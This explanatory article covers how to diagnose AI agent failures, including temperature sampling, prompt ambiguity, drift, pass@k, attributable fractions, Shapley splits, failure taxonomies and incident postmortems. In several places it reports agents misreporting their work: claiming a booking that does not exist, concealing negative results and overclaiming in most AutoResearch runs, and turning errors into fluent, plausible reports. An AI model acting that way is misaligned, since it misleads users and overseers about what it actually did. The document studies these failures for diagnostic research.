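# Finding the causes of AI agent failures: ambiguous prompts, drift, sampling randomness and model weakness, and how far small-sample percentages can be trusted

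## What an agent run is and what can make it fail

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to repair code, change hotel bookings, process refunds and answer IT requests, but agents still fail often. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested a range of current models on 507 business tasks of this kind in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, completed about two thirds of its attempts.

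When an agent run fails, the instructions may have been unclear, or a small early mistake may have grown into a large one. The model may also have produced a bad output by chance, or it may have been unable to do the task. Developers and researchers often explain failures with a table of percentages drawn from a few dozen failed runs. How to interpret those percentages depends on how a run works.

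### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold in some papers), turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (usually called the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer such as the current folder, and finally the user's task. It sends the prompt to the model, which either replies with a message to the user, ending the loop, or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

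The prompt therefore keeps growing, and each new version begins with an exact copy of the old one. A mistaken assumption that the model wrote at step 3 is still part of its input at step 30. But when the text approaches the maximum length the model can take in, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may leave out an important detail.

The full record of one attempt is its trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as one long sequence:

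τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Gₖ ⊕ Rₖ

Here C₁ is the initial prompt, each G is a stretch of model output, each R is what the tools returned, and ⊕ means joining end to end. The trajectory can be misleading about how the task turned out. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the world after the run.

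### Drawing one token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe generation as two steps, computing the probability of the next token given everything before it and then sampling from that distribution.

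A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. Teaching material from the University of New Mexico explains that the software divides each score by the temperature T before the conversion, so that a token with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.2, the top token's probability rises to over 99%. At T = 1.4, it falls to 58%, and the least likely token's probability rises to about 14%. At T = 0, the model always picks the top token, so two runs on the same input should be identical.

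Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs still differed at temperature 0, and they point to rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel computation and the way servers group requests into batches. Some of the newest models don't allow temperature 0 at all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature setting out, and the programming site Real Python notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. An investigator therefore can't turn off the randomness to see whether the failure goes away.

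Each token the model draws is added to the input for the next draw and shifts all the probabilities that follow. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from a coding task in Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run turned to searching for a particular class and the other to checking the source code. The first run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Many later tokens also differed, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that token 94 determined the result.

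### The candidate causes

A prompt is ambiguous when there is more than one reasonable reading of what it asks the agent to do. Anthropic reports a case from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks: if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the test looks in one particular place, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. A prompt can also lack information without being ambiguous. In the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, the simulated customer's opening request deliberately leaves out facts, which the customer supplies if the agent asks. An agent that guesses instead has failed at part of the job, and it would be odd to blame the prompt. Ambiguity also differs from prompt sensitivity, in which results change when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. This can happen even when the instructions are clear.

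The Django runs suggest token-level drift, in which small differences in tokens or steps change the later steps and build up within one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how a reasoning error near the start can cascade, with the damage visible only at the end. Such failures are hard to trace because the error occurs long before its visible effect.

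Sampling variance is the difference in outcome between runs of the same agent on the same task under the same settings. The variation that researchers measure usually comes from other sources as well as the random sampling of tokens. For example, a tool may time out in one run and respond in the next. In customer-service tests, a second language model often plays the customer, and its replies vary too.

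Model weakness is failure that persists across runs, reasonable wordings and harnesses because the model cannot do the task. The definition is strict because sources disagree about what it means when an agent never succeeds at a task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) treats consistent failure as a sign of a capability gap, and mixed results as a sign that the model can do the task but not reliably. Anthropic warns that with leading models, zero successes in a hundred attempts most often means the task is broken. Repeating the run with the same wording and harness cannot show which explanation is right, because a faulty test would also fail every attempt.

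The remaining possible cause of failure is a fault in the harness or the test, which can change scores a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced their results exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Several repairs were made together, so their separate effects are unknown, and one of the faults, the ambiguous task descriptions, was itself a kind of ambiguity. Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the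 fewest computing resources.

### Why one failure can fall under several headings

These causes are of different kinds. Ambiguity is a property of the input, and a careful reader can often spot it before the agent starts. Drift develops over the course of one run. Sampling variance describes differences among a set of runs, so a single run has none. Weakness is a property of the model relative to a task, while harness and test faults lie in the setup around the model.

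Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the old reports", meaning that it should archive them. In seven runs out of ten, the agent does so. In the other three, it lists files to delete and then deletes them. The instruction was ambiguous, chance determined which interpretation each run followed, and the later steps in the failed runs moved further from what the user wanted. A stronger model might have stopped to ask. Ambiguity, sampling randomness, drift and model weakness can therefore all contribute to the same failure.

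Published accounts of agent failure connect the causes in much the same way. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that when a system prompt leaves behaviour open, an agent takes different paths on identical inputs. They compare the agent's runs to find differences in meaning that go with success or failure, then use those differences to work out what the prompt omitted. They therefore treat variation between runs as evidence of ambiguity. *Capable but Unreliable* instead treats this variation as the origin of drift, because random sampling pushes a run off the successful path. Huo and colleagues observe that a developer may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, an accident of sampling, a condition in the environment or some interaction of these.

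### Success at least once and success every time

Sampling variance exists only across runs, so measuring it requires repeated runs of the same task. The two standard measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. pass@k comes from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a correct answer. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, introduced pass^k for work where consistency matters. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on a task and the runs are independent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%.

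Researchers don't know the true chance of success, so they estimate both measures from n runs of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With seven successes in ten runs, the estimates for k = 3 are 119/120, or 99%, and 35/120, or 29%.

Together, the two measures can distinguish agents that have the same average success rate. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest averages 50%, and so does an agent that has an even chance on every task. The first agent's pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%, while the second's are 87.5% and 12.5%. Real agents can come close to the second pattern. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, and the model Qwen3.8-27B, which averaged 51.7%, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks and every time on 10.93%.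 On about 78% of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

By contrast, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of the 18 tasks in one group of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work. This rules out the possibility that the model usually succeeds at these tasks and failed by chance. The model may have been too weak, the test may have been at fault, or the instructions may have led the model to the same wrong reading each time.

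### An invented breakdown

In a hypothetical example, a team collects 20 failed runs of its agent, reads the trajectories and gives each run one label.

| Label given to the run | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt ambiguity | 9 | 45% |
| Token-level drift | 6 | 30% |
| Sampling variance | 5 | 25% |

The table lists almost half of the failures under prompts, which seems to be a reason to rewrite the prompts first. However, it has no row for model weakness or a faulty test, so any failure with one of those causes has been counted under another heading.

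Twenty runs may be too few to support percentages. Moving a single run from one label to another changes two of the shares by five points each, and even if every label were correct, the confidence interval around 45% (the range of values compatible with the data) would be wide. Small samples are still useful for detecting large improvements, which is much easier than estimating what share of failures belongs under each label. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, on the grounds that early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample.

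The categories also may not be causes. Li and colleagues sorted failures under exclusive headings too, and put 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures under "tool usage", but they describe their labels as "observable diagnostics rather than unique causal explanations". The invented table comes without that caution. Its shares add up to 100% because the team allowed one label per run, but shares of causes need not add up to 100% when a failure depends on several things at once. Calling ambiguity the cause of nine failures implies that clearer instructions would have prevented them, and the team never ran the agent with clearer instructions.

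## Whether causes of failure can have percentage shares

In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a cause of a case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which the case would not have occurred when it did, all else being the same. By this counterfactual test, a factor caused an agent's failure if removing it, and changing nothing else, would have prevented the failure.

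Removing a factor means replacing it with something else, and the share of failures attributed to it depends on the replacement. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, uses obesity as an example. Diet changes, gene therapy and liposuction could all reduce obesity, but with very different effects on mortality, so the number of deaths due to obesity has no definite value until someone specifies the intervention. Model weakness has the same problem. Swapping in a slightly stronger model might prevent three failures out of forty, while a much stronger one might prevent thirty.

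### One failure, the failure rate and variation between runs

The counterfactual test is about a single failure, but nobody can observe the answer directly. If a developer reruns a failed task with clearer instructions and it succeeds, the model has also sampled new tokens, so the run might have succeeded with the old instructions too. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to return to the same saved state twice, take a different action each time, and couple the later random draws so that luck differs less between the two branches. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that this coupling becomes difficult once the branches contain different text.

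Repeated runs can more easily show how much a factor changes the failure rate. If F is the current failure rate and F₀ is the rate after removing the factor, then

attributable fraction = (F − F₀) / F

A developer can estimate this fraction without knowing which particular failures the change would have prevented.

The share of variation that a factor explains describes how far differences in outcome go along with differences in the factor. If all 100 runs use the same ambiguous instructions, the wording explains none of the variation in outcomes because it doesn't vary, even though clearer instructions might prevent most of the failures.

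### Two remedies for forty failures

Suppose an agent answers questions about a company's accounts and fails in 40 of 100 runs. The developer tries two remedies, separately and then together. One is clearer instructions, and the other is voting, in which the harness draws several answers and returns the most common one. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out sampling error.

| Setup | Failures in 100 runs | Failures prevented | Share of the original 40 |
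|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40 | – | – |
| Clearer instructions | 12 | 28 | 70% |
| Voting | 16 | 24 | 60% |
| Both | 8 | 32 | 80% |

The attributable fractions are 70% for unclear instructions and 60% for unlucky sampling. They add up to 130%, but applying both remedies prevents only 80% of the failures.

The arithmetic is right, and the mismatch arises because the two remedies prevent some of the same failures. If neither remedy spoils a run that would have succeeded, and no failure needs both remedies at once, then either remedy alone would have prevented 28 + 24 − 32 = 20 of the failures. For example, a user might ask about "last year", meaning the financial year, and the model might take it to mean the calendar year in a minority of its samples. Either clearer instructions or voting across the samples would then prevent the failure.

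In another 8 failures, most samples contain the misreading, so voting doesn't help but clearer instructions do. In 4, the model occasionally makes an arithmetic mistake unrelated to the wording, and only voting helps. Neither remedy fixes the last 8. The 20 shared failures count towards both fractions, which accounts for the 50-point gap between 130% and 80%.

### Failures that need several causes at once

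Rothman's 1976 model of disease was designed for this situation. In the model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the outcome, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with a light switch. The light also needs a power supply, sound wiring and a working bulb, but people tend to name the switch as the cause because it usually acts last. The light stays off if any component is missing, so every component passes the counterfactual test.

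Rothman and Greenland then give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. It would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 of every 12 cases (75%) and drinking for 8 (67%). These shares add up to more than 100% because some cases count toward both causes. With more component causes, a case can count toward more of them, and the sum of the fractions has "no upper limit".

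This means that subtracting one cause's share from 100% doesn't give the most that other causes can account for. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland reject the objection because it assumes that each case has only one cause. Likewise, the 70% for unclear instructions doesn't limit everything else to 30% of the agent's failures, since voting alone would prevent 60%.

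The counterfactual test can also miss causes. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) discusses people who acquire two complete sets of causes for an illness and would have become ill from either set alone. Similarly, an agent might have an ambiguous date in its instructions and a broken search tool, either of which would have ruined the run. Repairing either one alone leaves the failure in place, so neither passes the test. A similar problem arises when researchers measure each agent's contribution to a team by removing one agent at a time. If every agent has an identical duplicate, each agent's measured contribution falls to zero, according to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

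Double counting and missed causes can cancel out. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, use an example of two people with different susceptibilities that can be adapted to two failed runs, each with unclear instructions and an unlucky draw. The first run would have failed with either problem, while the second failed only because it had both. Removing either problem alone rescues only the second run, so each problem's attributable fraction is 50% and the total is 100%, even though the second failure is counted twice and the first is not counted at all. A total of 100% is therefore no evidence that each failure had a single cause.

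### Making the shares add up

If the developer applies the remedies one after the other, the contributions do add up to the total. Clearer instructions prevent 28 failures and voting then prevents 4 more. In the opposite order, voting prevents 24 and clearer instructions prevent another 8. Both orders prevent 32 failures, but the credit for each remedy depends heavily on which comes first.

Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, discuss both these sequential fractions and their average over every possible order. The average is the same calculation as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Here it gives

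clearer instructions: (28 + 8) / 2 = 18

voting: (24 + 4) / 2 = 14

That leaves 8 failures unexplained. The shares of the original 40 are 45%, 35% and 20%, which look like an ordinary breakdown of causes.

The shares follow a convention that every order of applying the remedies counts equally, which here means crediting each remedy with ten of the 20 shared failures. No experiment could confirm that split, because each of the 20 failures needed both problems. Clearer instructions would prevent 28 failures if the developer tried them first and 8 if voting were already in place, so the 18 credited to them is an average of the two results rather than a forecast.

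The split also depends on which remedies are included. Suppose the developer adds a third, telling the agent to ask whenever a request is unclear, and it prevents the same 28 failures as the clearer instructions. The Shapley rule divides each failure equally among the remedies that would have prevented it, so each remedy is now credited with 10⅔ failures. Voting's share drops from 35% to 27%, although it still prevents as many failures as before.

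Calculating the split means testing combinations of remedies. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this for all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of five components of an agent's scaffold. Larger sets need an approximation, and Ferguson and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 1,000 randomly chosen orders. They also warn that removing one risk factor can alter another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. Clearer instructions might likewise reduce drift by shortening an agent's runs, and a calculation that treats unclear instructions and drift as separate causes would miss this.

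### Why explaining variation doesn't apportion causes

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) compares two ways for two men to build a wall. If both lay bricks, it is fair to measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man lays all the bricks while his partner prepares the mortar, comparing the volumes of brick and mortar makes no sense as a measure of who built more of the wall. Lewontin argues that when causes interact, it is impossible in principle to say how much of a single result is due to each.

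Geneticists couldn't say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes, so they had instead asked how much of the variation in height across a population was associated with genetic differences. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with a different one. The answer depends on how common different genes and environments are in the population, so it can change even if genes and environments still affect height in the same way.

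For agents, the equivalent of the population is the set of runs somebody chose to collect. A company that tests one model with twenty prompts will find that prompts explain a lot of the variation and the choice of model explains none. If it tests twenty models with one prompt, it will find the reverse.

Removing a source of variation also doesn't necessarily reduce the total variation. Lewontin shows that putting every organism in the same environment can increase it, if the genetic types differ most in that environment. Making every team use the same prompt could have the same effect if the prompt works well for some models and poorly for others.

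Lewontin allows one exception, when effects add. If clearer instructions always prevented 16 of the 40 failures and voting always prevented another 10, whatever else was in place, shares of 40% and 25% would hold whichever fix came first. The effects in the original example can't add like this, because 28 and 24 total more than 40. Lewontin also thinks people assume additivity far too readily, often because they find little interaction in a narrow range of conditions and conclude that there is none elsewhere.

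### The case for a single label

The best argument for giving each failure a single cause is that developers with limited time must choose what to fix first. *DCFA* (2026), which presents a method for locating errors in multi-agent systems, relies on this argument. The method looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, on the grounds that this is the most useful place to make a repair.

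Two labellers could understand every run perfectly and still classify the 20 shared failures differently, as the first two rows below show.

| Treatment of the 20 shared failures | Instructions | Sampling | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All go under instructions | 28 (70%) | 4 (10%) | 8 (20%) |
| All go under sampling | 8 (20%) | 24 (60%) | 8 (20%) |
| Shapley split | 18 (45%) | 14 (35%) | 8 (20%) |

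A developer who saw only the second row would start with voting, which would prevent 24 failures instead of 28. Dismissing the instructions as a minor problem would be a worse mistake, because clearer ones would prevent 70% of the failures. Single labels are a good guide to what to fix first only if the labeller has a rule for shared failures and the rule favours the more effective remedy. Someone has to try the remedies to find out which one that is.

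The cost of each fix matters too. Voting over five samples makes each answer about five times as expensive, while editing the instructions costs very little. Levine similarly complains that people in public health rank risk factors by attributable fraction without asking whether a workable intervention exists.

Identifying the right first remedy may help little in choosing the second. *More Is Not Always Better* found 183 cases in which a scaffold component added more to a larger set of components than to a smaller one, and concludes that picking components one at a time by their immediate benefit is unreliable. Single labels are therefore a reasonable way to choose the first remedy, but the developer should measure again after each change.

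Developers can also set priorities without exclusive labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to a failure, then ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, sometimes because they had different strategies in mind. For example, one expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code. A step that all three marked is a sensible place to start, and the ranking still includes the other candidates.

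### Two definitions of the decisive step

Many researchers try to identify the step that caused a failure rather than the type of problem that caused it. They call this the decisive step, but they don't all define it the same way.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a rescue test. They imagine replacing a mistaken action with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps and adjusting the later ones. If this turns failure into success, the mistake is decisive, and if several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest:

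t* = the earliest step t such that correcting step t rescues the run

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return:

t* = the earliest step t such that every possible continuation after step t fails

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete reports that are more than a year old. At step 2, the agent gets the cut-off date wrong. At step 4, it reviews the list of files, which includes some from last month, and approves it. At step 5, it deletes the files permanently, and at step 6 it tells the user that the job is done. Under the rescue test, the cause is step 2, because the right date would have led to the right files. The point of no return is step 5, since the agent could have noticed the mistake at any time before the deletion. The files could have been saved either by improving how the agent calculates dates, which addresses step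 2, or by requiring confirmation before a permanent deletion, which addresses step 5.

Chen and colleagues add a rule that could produce a third answer. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they assign the failure to the missed check. If the review at step 4 was meant as a safeguard, the failure would be assigned to that step, even though the files still existed at that point.

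The rescue test also has variants. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which, read literally, repairs every later mistake along with the first. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lets the run continue from the corrected step, so the agent can still go wrong later. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would make the run succeed, but when several steps qualify, its system compares how directly each one explains the failure.

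Choosing one step as the cause doesn't remove the problem of shared causes. The files disappeared because the agent got the date wrong and then approved the list. Shah shows that when a failure needs two bad steps, testing each while leaving the other unchanged makes both look fully responsible, so their effects add up to about 200%. The Shapley rule assigns half of the responsibility to each step.

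All these definitions assume that a corrected run would either always succeed or always fail, but an agent that samples its tokens can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If the developer restarted the deletion task many times from just before each step and let the agent choose again, it might succeed in 80% of restarts from before step 2, 35% from before step 4, 2% from before step 5 and none from before step 6. "Correcting this step rescues the run" then has to mean that the correction raises the chance of success by some chosen amount, and "every continuation fails" that the chance of success is at or below some threshold. In this example, the point of no return is step 5 if the threshold is zero, but step 4 if it is 5%, because only 2% of continuations succeed after step 4.

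A restart from before step 1, which is harmless, would also succeed about 80% of the time because the agent gets another chance to calculate the date, and this makes step 1 look like a cause. Shah's rule in *Causal Agent Replay* is therefore to pick the latest step at which choosing again makes a statistically detectable difference, rather than the step with the largest effect. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. In the deletion example, the result depends on how many restarts the developer runs. Twenty restarts from before step 5 would probably produce no successes, so the rule would pick step 4, but two thousand would produce about forty, and the rule would pick step 5.

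## Counting failure types in transcripts and incident records

Restarting a run thousands of times from every step takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually start by reading transcripts. They note the problems they see, group similar ones and define each group. The resulting list of types is called a failure taxonomy. They then label a larger set of runs and report how often each type occurs. Other researchers sort bug reports and incident investigations from agents already in use.

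### Building a taxonomy

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, classifies failures in systems where several agents work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it using grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from the data instead of starting with a checklist. Annotators read more than 150 transcripts from five systems, including ChatDev, whose agents play the roles in a software company, and AppWorld, whose agents operate services such as Gmail and Spotify. Each annotator spent over 20 hours reading. They compared each new problem with those already listed and stopped when new transcripts revealed no new types of failure.

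Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the definitions the same way. They independently labelled the same five transcripts and agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They rewrote, merged, split and dropped definitions, then tried again. By the last round, kappa had reached 0.88 and the list had shrunk from 18 types to 14. By then the annotators had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements, so a newcomer working from the written definitions might agree with them less.

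| Group | Types of failure in MAST |
|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; going off task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own reasoning |
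| Verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

A reader can recognise all of these failure types in a transcript without knowing their causes. An agent might fail to ask for clarification because the model is bad at noticing ambiguity, or it might ask in most runs and have happened to guess in this one. The transcript gets the same label in both cases, and MAST has no heading for sampling variance or model weakness.

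Labelling by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions to a judge model, OpenAI's o1, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77. On two systems held out of development, agreement was 0.79. The published dataset has since grown to 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. A judge model labelled all of them, while the file of human labels from the agreement study covers only 19.

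Reading transcripts is a good way to discover unexpected kinds of failure, but the resulting list depends on which systems produced the transcripts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams in which each agent keeps its own private information. It adds types that MAST lacks, such as "undiscovered capability". Three of MAST's types, including loss of conversation history, require a shared process, so they don't arise in these teams.

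### What each percentage is a share of

In the April 2025 version of their study, Cemri and colleagues classed 42% of the failure labels as specification problems, 37% as misalignment between agents and 21% as verification problems. A run can have several labels, so these percentages don't show how many runs had each type of failure. For example, if every failed run had one specification problem and two verification problems, specification would account for a third of the labels but occur in all of the failed runs.

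Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of figure in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks based on published scientific papers, for a total of 800 runs. A judge agent examined each run's logs, code, data and final report for 45 failure patterns. It found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run, counting each pattern at most once per run. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. In 78.1% (625 runs), the agent overclaimed and concealed negative results.

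| Denominator for the 625 runs with overclaiming | Share |
|---|---|
| All 800 runs | 78.1% |
| All 12,712 labels | 4.9% |
| The roughly 4,260 labels in the same root-cause group | 14.7% |

All three percentages are correct, but a reader who saw only 4.9% might think overclaiming was rare. Splitting a common pattern into two narrower ones could also add labels to its group even if the agents behaved the same way. The 78.1% isn't a share of failures either, because the judge examined every run, and 70 of the 100 tasks were open-ended, with no score to separate success from failure.

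Dixit (2026) instead gave each failure a single label in *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*. The agent used a Gemini model to plan edits and analyses of photographs, ran the plan with vision tools, and had a second Gemini model check the result. The breakdown resembles the invented one for the 20 failed runs, with headings for both drift and ambiguity:

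| Label | Share |
|---|---|
| Semantic drift | 28% |
| Detection miss | 22% |
| Under-correction | 20% |
| Ambiguity | 18% |
| Tool misfire | 12% |

Semantic drift here means that the agent departs from the intent of the instruction, for example by editing one object when the instruction covered all of them. This is broader than the token-level drift in the Django example. Dixit used the ambiguity label where an underspecified instruction led the checking model to reject several plausible outputs, so some of the 18% may be due to an overly strict checker.

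Dixit also removed timeouts, corrupted files and tool exceptions before sorting the rest. If those errors had caused 500 failures on top of 2,000 classified ones, counting them would have lowered drift's share from 28% to about 22%. The actual number of classified failures is unclear. Dixit reports 2,000, but the experiment had 2,000 image-and-task pairs, and about 62% of those pairs succeeded at the first attempt.

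Giving each failed run a single label can discard most of what a reader finds in it. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs from IT-Bench, a set of IT operations tasks such as diagnosing an outage. The runs used the same kind of agent with three different models. Failed runs averaged 2.6 types of failure with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. One label per run would have left out about four fifths of the findings for GPT-OSS-120B.

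Sebin and colleagues interpret the higher counts as cascades, in which a small early mismatch between reasoning and action leads the agent away from the task. That is plausible, but a count of failure types per run doesn't show which failure came first. An agent that runs longer also has more chances to be given failure labels.

### Which runs enter the sample

The choice of tasks affects the percentage of failures assigned to each type. In *Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied ten systems built on Dify and Coze, two platforms for assembling agents with little programming. They collected 293 failures from their own tests and 14 from users' public reports. One system, which repaired programs, failed 62 of its 100 tests, while a code-writing system failed 21 of 163. The program-repair system therefore accounted for a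 fifth of all the failures, so its most common faults had a large influence on the overall breakdown.

Ma and colleagues used the rescue test to attribute each failure to the cause of its earliest decisive error. The two most common causes were limits of knowledge or reasoning and poor prompt design, with more than fifty failures each. A company whose agents mainly answer product questions couldn't expect the same proportions.

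Researchers sometimes set the mix of runs they read by dividing the runs into groups, called strata, and sampling from each. Suppose a travel company has 900 failed booking runs and 100 failed refund runs. Ambiguous instructions contributed to 10% of the booking failures and 60% of the refund failures, so the true overall share is (90 + 60) / 1,000 = 15%. If the company reads 50 runs from each group, it will find that ambiguous instructions contributed to about 5 booking failures and 30 refund failures, which is 35% of the sample.

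The equal split is sensible if the company wants to learn about refunds, which a random sample of 100 would include only about ten times. But the raw 35% doesn't describe failures at large. To recover the overall share, the company has to weight each group's share by the group's size:

overall share = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%

The alternative is to sample each group in proportion to its size, as Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) did with bug reports in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They took 385 faults from 13,602 closed issues and merged pull requests (accepted changes to the code) in 40 open-source agent projects. Of these faults, 234 came from frameworks, 75 from libraries, 39 from tools and 37 from applications. A random sample of 385 has a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. That margin applies only to the 13,602 reports, which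 had already passed through several filters.

### What issue trackers record

Shah and colleagues searched the closed issues and merged pull requests of popular Python projects on GitHub for keywords. Further rules reduced 24,193 candidates to 19,947. Two of the researchers checked 68 of these by hand and found that almost a third were not bugs. GPT-4.1 then removed the reports it classified as irrelevant, leaving the 13,602. On another sample of 68, its classifications matched a human reader's in about 85% of cases.

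The reports that Shah and colleagues wanted to remove included user mistakes and problems that nobody could reproduce. Removing them is reasonable in a study of software defects, but it makes ambiguous prompts and sampling randomness harder to identify as causes of agent failure. Maintainers may treat an unclear instruction as a user mistake, and they may be unable to reproduce a failure that occurs in one run out of ten.

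The most common root causes were mismatched data formats, at 28.0%, and dependency drift, at 21.9%. Dependency drift means that a library the agent relies on has changed, not that the agent has drifted within a run. The list of 12 root causes includes neither unclear user instructions nor unlucky sampling. The entry called "configuration ambiguity" refers to settings that components interpret differently, not to ambiguous prompts.

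The root-cause counts in the table add up to 361 faults, but the whole sample has 385, so the 101 format mismatches are 28.0% of the faults in the table and 26.2% of the sample.

Shah and colleagues also looked for symptoms and root causes that tend to occur together. Of 28 failures to install a required library, 26 had dependency drift as their root cause. Of 24 cases in which the agent behaved strangely, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role, 12 occurred with problems in managing the agent's stored state. They describe these patterns as co-occurrence, not evidence of causation, but a developer can still use them to decide where to look first.

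In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8% said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. One respondent, however, objected that in many failures "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Software may process such an output without an error message, so it is less likely than a crash to lead to a bug report.

### What postmortems add

A postmortem is a detailed investigation of one incident, usually by the people who run the system. They can inspect server logs and settings that a transcript leaves out, and can often confirm the diagnosis by fixing the fault.

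One research team spent eight weeks recording silent failures in a personal assistant that had been in continuous use since March 2026. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had more than 4,000 automatic tests. The team wrote postmortems for 22 incidents, in which an error failed to reach a person in usable form at least 28 times. In the most dangerous incidents, the language model encountered an error or a gap in its data and turned it into a fluent, plausible report, so a user reading only the report would have had no reason to suspect a failure.

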